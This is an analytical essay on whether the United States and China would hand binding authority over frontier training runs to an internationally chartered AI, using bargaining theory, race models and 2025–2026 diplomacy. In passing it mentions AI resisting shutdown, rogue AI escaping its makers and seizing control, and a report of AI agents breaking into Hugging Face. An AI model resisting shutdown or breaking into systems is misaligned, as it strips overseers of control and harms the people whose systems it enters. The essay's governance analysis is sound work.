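# Why leading AI powers would or would not cede control to an internationally chartered AI

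## What would a leading power be giving up?

An internationally chartered AI is a proposed AI system that several states would create by agreement and that no member state could overrule alone. It would have binding authority over matters that no state can safely manage by itself, above all the building of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. No such institution exists, and none could exist over the objection of a leading power, a state able to build the most capable AI without foreign help or permission. Today the leading powers are the United States and, somewhat behind it, China.

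Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, finds no established literature that directly addresses the idea of an internationally chartered AI. The closest thing to a definition is Rost's "bounded superintelligent authority", which has five conditions. The system's abilities substantially exceed those of any human or human institution. Its constitution limits its authority to a named domain, such as resolving coordination failures or verifying that states keep a treaty. National and local institutions keep authority over everything else. Humans can suspend, replace or dissolve the system through override procedures in its constitution. Humans must also renew its mandate periodically. Rost offers no plan for building such a system and does not claim that anyone should.

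A leading power would immediately ask which humans can override the AI. If the United States could switch the system off by itself, it could quickly take back any control it had ceded. The definition of a chartered AI therefore has to specify that no member can overrule it alone.

### Who decides on a training run

States can give up control over AI by degrees. An easy way to compare these degrees is to ask who could stop an American company from starting a training run ten times larger than any before it. A training run is the long computation over huge amounts of data that creates a new AI model. Engineers measure its size in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic, and larger runs have generally produced more capable models.

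The smallest concession a leading power could make is to agree on common safety rules, and today's international rules hardly address the question. The United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have all signed the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes its obligations as principles that each state carries out through its own law, with a choice over how to treat private companies. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) lists the convention as non-binding as of March 2026, with 18 countries and the EU as signatories, while *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls it the only binding international treaty on AI. The difference may be one of wording, since a binding treaty binds nobody until enough states ratify it. Either way, the convention contains no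 duties aimed at general-purpose models, so each company makes its own decisions about training runs, subject to its country's law. At the national level, South Korea's AI law and a Chinese standards framework both single out systems near 10²⁶ FLOP for extra scrutiny, according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*.

Common rules can be far stricter than this. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit which holds that superintelligence built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty for the United States and China to sign first. The full text, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), opens with a ban on developing superintelligence "by any means". Under the rules described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), all training above 10²⁴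 FLOP would be illegal, including the company's giant run. That limit is well below current practice, since 2025 estimates suggest that about 30 models had already used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Even a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only with the approval of American and Chinese inspectors on site, and an international technical body could pause it midway.

The United States and China would be giving up a great deal, but at first they would be the only members of the council above the technical body. The council would act by unanimity, and either country could veto the technical body's decisions or withdraw on twelve months' notice. Another draft, *Article III* on the website If Anyone Builds It, has a council of fifteen, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council. In both drafts, people who answer to governments make the decisions.

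A joint project would instead require member states to stop frontier training at home and do it together. How much a leader loses depends on the voting rules. In one detailed version, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the United States would hold 52 percent of the votes. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can.) Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could approve a training run even if every other member objected, unless the members classed the run as a major decision.

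Under a chartered AI, neither the US nor the Chinese government would have a vote on whether a training run could go ahead. The company or its government would submit the plan, the system would assess it under its charter, and the ruling would stand unless members overrode it. An American president who disagreed could urge other members to use the override, but could not lawfully start the run in the meantime.

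Governments already hand binding decisions, such as setting interest rates, to unelected experts. Rost contrasts an AI system with central banks. Legislators can see whether inflation is on target, call central bankers to testify, and replace them through the appointments process. If one of these checks is weak, another can still work. Rost argues that once an AI system far outstrips its overseers, the checks weaken together, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its work.

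Most serious proposals go no further than a joint project. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* floated both a project run by major governments and an international inspectorate for the largest AI efforts. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) centers on giving other countries a real say over only a small number of decisions. No government appears to have proposed a chartered AI, although a little-noticed speech or working paper may have done so. The nearest official position favors human control. In late 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that only a human could launch a nuclear strike, as Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* recounts. Both governments thus refused to give a machine the final say over their gravest security decision, though the agreement covers only that decision and has no bearing on training runs.

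### What the leader loses and what it gets

A leading power would first miss having the final say over its own security. Suppose American intelligence concludes that China is secretly training a banned model, and the Pentagon wants to respond with a larger training run of its own. The chartered AI reviews the same evidence and refuses to allow it. Under an ordinary treaty, a state can ultimately act on its own judgment of the danger, but a member of this arrangement would have promised not to.

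A leading power would also give up the chance of a decisive advantage, a lead in AI large enough for its holder to impose its will on all other states. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026) suggest in *Thoughts on AGI and world government* that the first project to reach superintelligence might automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army very rapidly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from catching up. They call this speculative, and nobody knows how likely it is, since it depends on AI progress that is fast, sustained and concentrated in one project.

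A leading power would also be giving up its freedom to leave. MIRI's draft treaty already limits that freedom, because during the twelve months' notice the treaty's bodies may act to ensure that the departing state keeps no capacity to pursue superintelligence. A chartered AI would probably limit it further. The periodic renewal in Rost's definition formally gives members a way out, but a state that had closed its own frontier programme would have little to go back to. Rost also notes that nobody yet knows how to make a system accept shutdown when it is capable enough to resist. For these reasons, a prudent government would have to treat its signature as permanent.

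In return, the leading power's rival comes under the same limits. MIRI's treaty offers that too, but a two-member council that requires unanimity can deadlock, especially over an accusation of cheating, whereas a chartered AI would still issue a ruling.

The leader also hopes for a lower risk of catastrophe in return. MIRI starts from the premise that nobody gains from superhuman machines that go rogue, but that states still fear falling behind their rivals. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) adds the danger of takeover by whichever humans control superintelligence, and each of the two governments can easily imagine the other doing this. The lower risk depends on having an AI that at least tries to fulfil its mandate. Rost assumes such an AI, and concedes that the whole framework is moot if nobody can build one. A state that fears rogue superintelligence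 could also sign MIRI's treaty and halt development without putting an AI in charge. A chartered AI therefore has to be a better option than strict common rules, as well as better than an open race. To be better than the rules, it would have to settle disputes that the two governments cannot settle themselves, and allow some development that the treaty would stop.

### Why a deal that helps both sides can still fail

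Whether ceding control is worthwhile for the leader depends on what it can expect if it refuses. The standard approach to this question in political science draws on *Rationalist Explanations for War*, in which Fearon (1995) asked why states ever fight when both sides would lose less by agreeing to the same terms without a war.

In his example, two people can keep $100 if they agree on how to split it. If they don't agree, they can fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. That $30 is the outside option, what a party can expect to get without an agreement. The minimum share is the smallest share a party would prefer to its outside option, here just over $30. The bargaining range is the set of divisions that every party prefers to its outside option, here every split that leaves both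 people with more than $30. If the range is empty, no deal is possible.

Let *p* be the chance that side A wins, and let *c*A and *c*B be the two sides' costs of fighting as fractions of the prize. A will accept any share above *p* − *c*A, and B will let A have any share below *p* + *c*B. The range of shares acceptable to both is *c*A + *c*B wide, so it exists whenever fighting costs anything. If the dollar costs stay fixed, the range becomes a smaller fraction of the prize as the prize grows. When fighting costs each side $20, the range is 40 percent of a $100 prize but 4 percent of a $1,000 prize.

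For a leading power, the equivalent of fighting is to keep racing, which brings expense, accidents and a danger of war. Fearon's reasoning about war applies here only if racing wastes something that both sides would rather keep. A leader that expects to win the race with little loss will insist on nearly all the control. Other states might then offer a side-payment, which is something of value other than a share of control, in exchange for its consent. The United States made such payments when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia, and in 1898 President McKinley explored buying Cuba from Spain to avoid a war over it.

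Fearon gives three reasons why states fail to settle. One is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, and a motive to bluff. If both people in the example feel sure of winning, each values the fight at $80, and no split of $100 will satisfy them. Talk does little to help, because a weak party would make the same boasts as a strong one. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies Fearon's model to conflict between AIs and humans, and notes that an AI system's capabilities are hard to measure. A government trying to assess a rival's secret models faces the same difficulty, with less access to the systems.

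Indivisible stakes are another possible reason, and the one Fearon finds least compelling. The dispute behind the Franco-Prussian war was over which prince would take the Spanish throne, which only one could hold at a time. Final authority over a training run looks similar, since the run either starts or it doesn't. But states can divide authority by subject, link it to other issues or pay for it. Powell (2006) argues that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems. Two claimants to a throne would both prefer drawing lots to fighting a war with even odds, but the loser of the draw would have no reason to accept the result.

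A commitment problem arises when a deal that all parties prefer fails because one of them will later have the power and the motive to break it. Suppose the example runs for ten years, with a new $100 each year, and the winner of a fight takes all the remaining money. Today the odds are even, so fighting now is worth 0.5 × $1,000 − $20 = $480 to each player, while splitting the money evenly for ten years is worth $500. But suppose that from the second year one player will win any fight nine times in ten. Fighting over the remaining $900 will then be worth 0.9 × $900 − $20 = $790 to that player, who will accept nothing less, leaving the other at most $110. Even if the rising player gives up the whole of the first $100, the declining player ends up with at most $210. The declining player therefore fights now, although both players would have preferred the even split.

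A sudden advance in one country's AI could shift the odds in the same way. The essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasons to states and concludes that private information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

Commitment problems exist between states because no authority above them can enforce their agreements. A chartered AI would be such an authority within its own domain, and this may be the best argument for having one. But it cannot enforce the agreement that creates it. While the members were building it, the strongest could seize the unfinished system or secretly build a more advanced one, and the others would have only that member's promise not to.

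## What do the United States and China say now?

Neither government appears to have taken a public position on a chartered AI. Both have said plenty about weaker arrangements, such as global regulators, common safety rules and talks. Those statements are relevant because a government that refuses to obey a regulator staffed by humans will probably refuse to obey a machine with the same powers. Since September 2026 the Trump administration has called all artificial intelligence "super intelligence", or SI, so American officials who say "SI" usually mean AI in general, including today's chatbots, rather than systems far more capable than any human.

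### Washington rejects a global authority

American officials have objected to international control of AI for more than a year. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to centralize control of AI. Trump told the General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Kovac, *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address*, 2026).

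Trump gave two arguments. He likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he regards as a hoax, and he said that whoever masters AI first will win. According to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026), he added that the United States was "leading now over China by a lot" and would keep it that way. If Trump refused only because he doubted the danger, a bad enough accident might change his mind. But an accident would do much less to weaken the argument about winning, which gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. He also doesn't dismiss the danger entirely, since he told the assembly that "we have to be careful".

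Kratsios returned to the Security Council the next day. Hürriyet Daily News (2026) reports that the United States opposed a global regulatory body there, and that Kratsios urged each government to build its own expertise and institutions and wanted international cooperation to focus on sharing best practices. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading American AI companies, asked for considerably more at the same meeting. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted agreements against using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification and international reporting of serious incidents, but he did not ask for an international body that could stop a training run.

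An American official also said in September that Washington would press the members of the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, not to create new institutions to oversee AI (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*, 2026).

On 16 November, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of them, and the United States already limited which ones China could buy. Chinese companies could still rent computing time on better chips in data centres abroad, but the new rule restricts that access. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the H200, from the second tier of the American company Nvidia's AI chips, remains the best chip China can buy under licence. He also said that Chinese buyers had ordered few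 H200s because China is trying to build its own chips. Trump said that week that he would accept selling China no chips at all, though he acknowledged the drawback that "China makes chips too."

The chip rule is better evidence of American intentions than the speeches, because it carried risks for the United States. Chip makers may lose business, and the Commerce Department issued the rule three days before Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in China. The Chinese foreign and commerce ministries both objected to it.

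### Beijing wants global governance, without giving up authority

Chinese officials sound much friendlier to international control. Xinhua's *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes AI as an "international public good". At the Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulatory frameworks and emergency response mechanisms. In Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi said he wanted AI to develop as a symphony of international cooperation instead of one country's solo, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI or putting one country's security above that of others. InfoCom contrasts those remarks with American export controls, which Washington justifies on national security grounds.

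The day before Xi spoke, 29 states signed an agreement to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, or WAICO, headquartered in Shanghai. Premier Li Qiang had proposed it a year earlier. Eight more states joined soon afterwards, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), a report by a European project that follows Chinese standards policy. The 37 members include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa. Neither the United States nor any member of the European Union has joined.

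WAICO would have been an obvious place for China to start if it were willing to put its own developers under an international authority. SESEC describes a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can also admit observers and set up working groups. The organisation will train people, support joint research, match AI suppliers with countries that want AI, and help the UN with its own AI work. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of mostly post-Soviet states, also lists harmonising technical standards and supporting open-source software. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) refers to keeping AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

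None of these accounts mentions a power to inspect developers, license training runs or punish members, and SESEC lists respect for national sovereignty among WAICO's principles. On this description, a Chinese company such as Alibaba or DeepSeek can train any model that Chinese law allows, as it could before the signing. It is less clear how far the Council's decisions bind members on matters such as technical standards, but even a binding standard for making software work together would be far weaker than a veto over training runs.

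China also gives up very little at present by supporting global rules. Chinese diplomats can ask for strict international regulation knowing that the United States will refuse, so China never has to show whether it would have obeyed. WAICO may also increase Chinese influence. SESEC notes that most members have limited technical capabilities, and leaves open whether they will adopt Chinese-led standards. Xi also offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, which may earn China goodwill without limiting what it does at home.

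### What the two governments have agreed

So far the two governments have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other about AI incidents. After Xi's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical apart from the name. The two sides would exchange views on risks and benefits, meet again in November, and set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, but reports no major breakthroughs from the summit as a whole.

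In October, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that one likely trigger for the incident channel would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own over many steps, breaking into computers in either country. Over the summer, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models had already broken into Hugging Face, a private company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. Before the channel could work, Triolo said, each government would need a domestic system requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one warns the other.

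A warning leaves each government free to decide what to do about it. Even so, Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries' relationship would allow. He thinks any cooperation on AI is harder because the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent described a slightly wider agenda. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about how far American and Chinese interests differ.

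Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made by SI, and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first promise is broader, since it would cover a drone choosing where to fly, while the second might cover little more than starting a war. Either would go further than the 2024 agreement between Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear launches.

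VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, reports that Xi called for both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, and it mentions no deal about military decisions. Bessent may still have described the conversation accurately, but either government could abandon an unwritten understanding without having to admit breaking it.

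Trump made a broader announcement at the White House on 20 November, saying that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China, and reports that he did not say what the guardrails would be or when they would be negotiated. In an interview after the summit, Trump said he was open to "reasonable" regulation, but not if it would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". That condition would exclude most measures that could stop a company from training its next model.

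Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration in Shenzhen that does not mention AI but bears on any international authority. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (Xinhua, 2026) describes state consent as "of paramount importance" and warns the International Criminal Court and similar bodies not to abuse their jurisdiction. A chartered AI would have its members' consent when they founded it, but would run into trouble years later when it ruled against a member that no longer consented.

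The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December 2026, where officials expect Trump and Xi to meet for the fourth time this year. The preparations don't point towards a new authority. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* lists the summit's three main themes as deregulation, energy and innovation in AI. The United States did not invite the heads of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, who normally attend. *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026) describes this as part of an effort to streamline the agenda. Britain may be more receptive when it takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Its foreign secretary has promised to put AI at the centre of that presidency and says that companies cannot be left to protect the public.

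### Whose human control?

The United States and China disagree about global governance, but both insist that humans must stay in charge of AI. Xi said so in Shanghai in July, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. On a plain reading, a chartered AI with final authority over training runs would contradict that position.

Bessent's statement leaves more room for a chartered AI than Xi's does. Bessent said that no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved", which means that a human has to approve it. A chartered AI that could only forbid actions would not break this rule, but one that could launch an operation by itself, such as a cyberattack on a secret data centre, would. Xi's demand that AI always remain under human control is much wider, and it seems to rule out even an AI that could only veto a government's decisions.

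Supporters of a chartered AI could reply that humans would keep control because the members could jointly override the system. But Xi is unlikely to regard an override that needs American votes as control, and Trump would surely feel the same about one that needs Chinese votes. When either government demands human control, it probably means control by its own officials.

### How far to believe them

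A government has good reasons to hide what it would accept. In Fearon's example of splitting $100, someone who admits they would settle for $31 will probably get no more than that, so it makes sense to demand $60 and sound immovable. Trump's refusals and Xi's appeals for global rules therefore reveal little about the least either country would accept, because leaders could be expected to say such things whether they meant them or were bargaining. News of an agreement can mislead in the opposite direction. Bessent presented the military understanding as a major achievement of Trump's trip, so he had a reason to make it sound firm.

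Positions can also move quickly. Trump went from denouncing a "globalist scheme" to promising joint guardrails with Xi in under two months. He kept his older objection, telling the APEC summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The simplest explanation is that he dislikes bodies in which many countries have a say but will make limited deals with Xi alone. If so, he might object less to a chartered AI founded by the United States and China than to a UN regulator. He would still have to accept rulings he could not veto, and he has not come close to saying he would.

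Even the chip rule is ambiguous evidence of what Washington might accept. It shows that the administration wants a longer lead over China and will give something up to get it. A government that never intended to share control would want a longer lead, but so would one that expected to negotiate later and hoped for better terms.

Trump's term ends in January 2029, and his successor may think differently about AI. Both countries' dislike of outside jurisdiction will probably last longer. No president of either party has taken the United States into the International Criminal Court since it opened in 2002, and China has not joined either.

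On 20 November, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (quoted by Frudd in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, 2026). This may be his most informative remark, because it gives a reason that others can examine rather than just a refusal. If the winner does take everything, a leading power has to compare a guaranteed share of control with its chance of getting all of it, and even the country in front is not certain to win.

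## When is a share of control worth more than a chance at all of it?

The United States might do better to sign an agreement to share control even if the winner of the AI race would take everything, because the race could also end in catastrophe. A short calculation shows when sharing is the better choice.

### The minimum share

Suppose two states are racing to build superintelligence. Let *c* be the probability that the race ends in catastrophe for everyone, perhaps because an AI escapes its makers' control. (In Fearon's example, *c* stood for the cost of fighting.) If there is no catastrophe, a state expects to win with probability *p*. If full control is worth 1, and defeat and catastrophe are both worth 0, then racing is worth (1 − *c*) × *p* to that state.

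The two states could found a chartered AI instead. A state's share of control, *x*, would depend on such things as its votes on overriding the system and its part of the income. The chartered AI might also end in catastrophe, with probability *d*. If half the control is worth half as much as all of it, signing is worth (1 − *d*) × *x*. The state will therefore accept any share of at least

(1 − *c*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *d*).

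Each power's minimum share is the smallest share of control it would accept instead of racing for all of it. A deal is possible only if the two powers' minimum shares add up to 1 or less. Goldstein describes war as a "costly lottery", in which each side accepts losses for a chance at the whole prize. In the AI race, each side similarly accepts extra risk of catastrophe for a chance at full control.

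Suppose, for illustration, that the race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and the chartered AI a 5 percent chance. A leader with a 60 percent chance of winning values the race at 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, so it needs a share of at least 0.48 ÷ 0.95, or about 50.5 percent. The follower, with a 40 percent chance, needs about 33.7 percent. That leaves about 15.8 percent of the control to bargain over, so a deal can leave both states better off than racing.

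The whole surplus comes from the chartered AI being safer than the race. If both had a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, the states' minimum shares would be 0.6 and 0.4, leaving no surplus. If the chartered AI were more dangerous than the race, no split would satisfy both states.

Confidence can also eliminate the surplus. Suppose the leader puts its chance of winning at 80 percent and the follower puts its own at 50 percent. These estimates add up to 130 percent, so they can't both be right, but each side will bargain on its own. The leader now wants a 0.67 share of control and the follower wants 0.42, for a total of 1.09. With these risks, a deal is possible only if the two estimates add up to no more than about 119 percent.

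The calculations so far assume that half the control is worth half as much as all of it. But many goods have diminishing returns, so each extra portion is worth less than the one before. A simple way to allow for this is to value a share at its square root, which makes a quarter of the control worth half as much as all of it. The minimum shares are then the squares of the earlier minimum shares, and even the overconfident pair can agree.

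| Beliefs about winning | Risk from race / chartered AI | Minimum shares, proportional value | Minimum shares, square-root value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 40% | 20% / 5% | 0.51 and 0.34 (total 0.84) | 0.26 and 0.11 (total 0.37) |
| 60% and 40% | 20% / 20% | 0.60 and 0.40 (total 1.00) | 0.36 and 0.16 (total 0.52) |
| 80% and 50% | 20% / 5% | 0.67 and 0.42 (total 1.09) | 0.45 and 0.18 (total 0.63) |

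The totals use unrounded figures. If each state values control at the square root of its share, both would accept some deal even when the chartered AI is as dangerous as the race, because they prefer a guaranteed share to a chance at all of it.

The two states can reach a deal without agreeing about the danger. Suppose the leader thinks the race and the chartered AI each carry a 5 percent risk, while the follower still puts the race's risk at 20 percent. If each state values control in proportion to its share, and the leader and follower put their own chances of winning the race at 60 and 40 percent, the leader needs a share of 0.6 and the follower 0.34. These total less than 1, so a deal exists. But the leader needs a larger share than it would if it feared the race, which gives every government a reason to sound unafraid.

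### Does a state want the second half as much as the first?

The square-root case depends on states valuing each extra bit of power less than the last, which is plausible for wealth. If superintelligence makes the world economy many times larger, a country with a quarter of the output would be far richer than any country is today, and it's hard to say what its people would do with the other three quarters. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a paper on how one AI should serve several people, companies or states, gives a similar example. Alice and Bob each value half a cake at 20 and a whole cake at 30, so a guaranteed half is better for each of them than a coin toss for the whole, which is worth 15 on average.

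Power over other states may work differently. If decisions need a simple majority, going from 49 to 51 percent of the votes matters more than going from 10 to 40. A government might also think that half the control is worth little because a rival with the other half could still threaten it. One way to represent this is to value each share at its square, so that half the control is worth only a quarter as much as all of it. In the first example, the leader would then need a share of about 0.71 and the follower about 0.58. These add up to more than 1, so no split could satisfy both.

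Both patterns could hold in the same government. A finance ministry may be content with a fraction of enormous wealth while the defence ministry thinks second place is worthless. This suggests dividing income and votes separately. Whether a state has diminishing returns may also depend on who runs its negotiation. A leader who personally wants to dominate the world would be especially unlikely to accept a half share.

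### How dangerous would the race be?

The risk of the race depends on how careful the racers choose to be, though the calculation above treats it as fixed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of this choice. Each team has a capability and picks a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

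Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster, the same assumption used in the minimum-share calculation.

Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities and have an enmity of 1. If the leader is ahead by 0.5, it can choose a safety level of at most 0.5, because a more careful leader would tempt the follower to cut its own safety far enough to overtake. The leader always wins the race, but with a 50 percent chance of disaster. If the chartered AI carries a 5 percent risk, the minimum-share formula implies that the leader would accept as little as about 0.53 of the control. The follower has no chance of winning, but it has bargaining power because its pressure makes the leader reckless.

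If the lead grows to 0.9, the risk falls to 10 percent and the leader wants a share of about 0.95. A closer race is therefore more dangerous, but in this respect it also makes a deal easier to reach.

Enmity and extra competitors also raise the risk of disaster. Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give a 42 percent chance of disaster for two hostile teams with publicly known capabilities between 0 and 2. Adding a third team raises it to 53 percent, while halving the enmity between two teams cuts it to 23 percent. The model is very simple, so these figures are not forecasts. Its main weakness here is that, at an enmity of 1, disaster counts as no worse than defeat, although most people would rather survive their country's defeat than die in a disaster.

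*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) allows for catastrophe being worse than losing the race, even when the winner takes everything. The paper is about a moratorium on superintelligence and does not cover a chartered AI. It is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors work with the Future of Life Institute, which organised a public call for a ban.

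In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. There's a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if a racing state wins and none if a pausing state wins, but pausing makes a state less likely to win when its rival races. A safe win is worth 1. A safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, running from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes all). In a catastrophe, both states lose *C*, which can be larger than 1. The chance of winning also depends on the gap in capability and on technological uncertainty (σ). When σ is high, a lead in capability and cutting corners both have less effect on who wins.

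For two equally capable states, with a winner-takes-all prize and σ at 0.1, the paper's formulas give two thresholds for *C*, at about 1.6 and 8.9. Below the lower threshold, each state races whatever the other does, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. Above the upper one, each state pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). Between the two, each state wants to match the other's choice (Trust). Raising σ to 0.2 lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. Lowering the winner's advantage to 0.7, with σ back at 0.1, lowers them to about 0.8 and 5.9.

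The last case, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, and *C* is 2. The follower races, since cutting corners is its only real chance of winning. The leader pauses anyway, because it will probably still win and wants to do so safely.

In this model, the leader would thus accept a moratorium more readily than the follower would, whereas one would expect the opposite for a chartered AI. This is because a pause doesn't divide control. If both states pause, one of them still wins in the end, and the leader keeps its 88 percent chance of winning. Under a chartered AI, the leader would have to give up that chance, so Roussel and colleagues' results can't show that a leader would agree to one.

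Their treatment of catastrophe does carry over, though. If catastrophe in the minimum-share example is as bad as full control is good, so that its value is -1 instead of 0, the leader with a 60 percent chance of winning needs a share of only 0.35 and the follower 0.18. Even the overconfident pair need just 0.52 and 0.26. The first version treated extinction as no worse than defeat, which made a deal look considerably harder than it may be.

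Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly see a potential AI catastrophe as severe. More than 30,000 people signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, and 64 percent of Americans polled opposed developing superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Governments also acted. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results, 28 countries signed a declaration on frontier AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain, and several countries set up safety institutes.

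This is good evidence that people worry more than they used to, but weaker evidence about *C*, because *C* measures how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the benefit of winning. News that makes AI look more dangerous can also make winning look more valuable. Political action can also be reversed, as when Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The 15 percent risk comes from surveys in which 38 to 51 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance of disaster, so it summarises opinion, not a measured failure rate.

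*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) is more pessimistic about pauses. It describes a "suicide region" in which states race even though they expect the race to leave them worse off, because being first is still better than being second. On this account, voluntary pauses are unlikely to work there because they don't change the payoffs. In the minimum-share calculation, a race worth less than nothing would produce a very low minimum share, possibly a negative one, so the size of the share wouldn't be the obstacle. The two states would sign almost any agreement that reliably stopped them both, and a chartered AI would have to be able to stop them reliably.

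But rivals sometimes restrain themselves without any authority over them. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-seeking firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at a steady rate. Getting ahead of that research exposes both firms to disaster. The paper compares two simple patterns, flat-out racing and restraint, in which the leader waits for safety research to catch up. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both are stable when it is intermediate, and only restraint is stable when it is high enough. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

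If both sides would slow down anyway, supporters of a chartered AI have a harder case to make. A leader that expected this would compare signing with a cautious competition it would probably win. Because that alternative is better for the leader than a reckless race, it would demand a larger minimum share of control before signing.

### When both sides expect to win

The overconfident pair in the example may be close to reality. Trump says the United States leads by a lot, while McGuire thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up. If Washington privately puts its chances at 80 percent and Beijing puts its own at 50, no split of control would satisfy both under the proportional version of the calculation.

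Ignorance about who was ahead would be less of an obstacle to a deal than disagreement. Two governments that didn't know might each put their chances at 50 percent, and each would then accept a 0.42 share of control. Disagreement makes a deal harder only when it leaves both sides too optimistic. If both were too pessimistic, a deal would be easier than the facts warranted.

The leader could try to prove its lead by showing the rival its best secret model, but it could lose part of that lead by doing so, because the rival might learn which methods work or which laboratory to steal from. The rival also has a reason to keep secrets, since admitting weakness would lower the share it could ask for. Armstrong and colleagues note that such secrecy can make trust, and therefore agreements, harder to reach.

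As a compromise, inspectors could test each side's models in a sealed facility and report only the scores. This would keep the methods secret, but Goldstein points out that there is no obvious way to turn a percentage of correct answers into a chance of victory. Two governments could agree on every score and still expect different outcomes over the next two years, because one is counting on its chips and the other on its engineers.

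Revealing the lead may also make the race itself more dangerous, as it does in Armstrong and colleagues' model when enmity is high. With two hostile teams again, and capabilities between 0 and 2, both teams choose full safety if neither knows even its own capability, and there is no disaster. The chance of disaster is 33 percent if each team knows only its own capability, and 42 percent if both teams know both capabilities. A team that discovers its rival is close behind has a strong motive to cut corners on safety.

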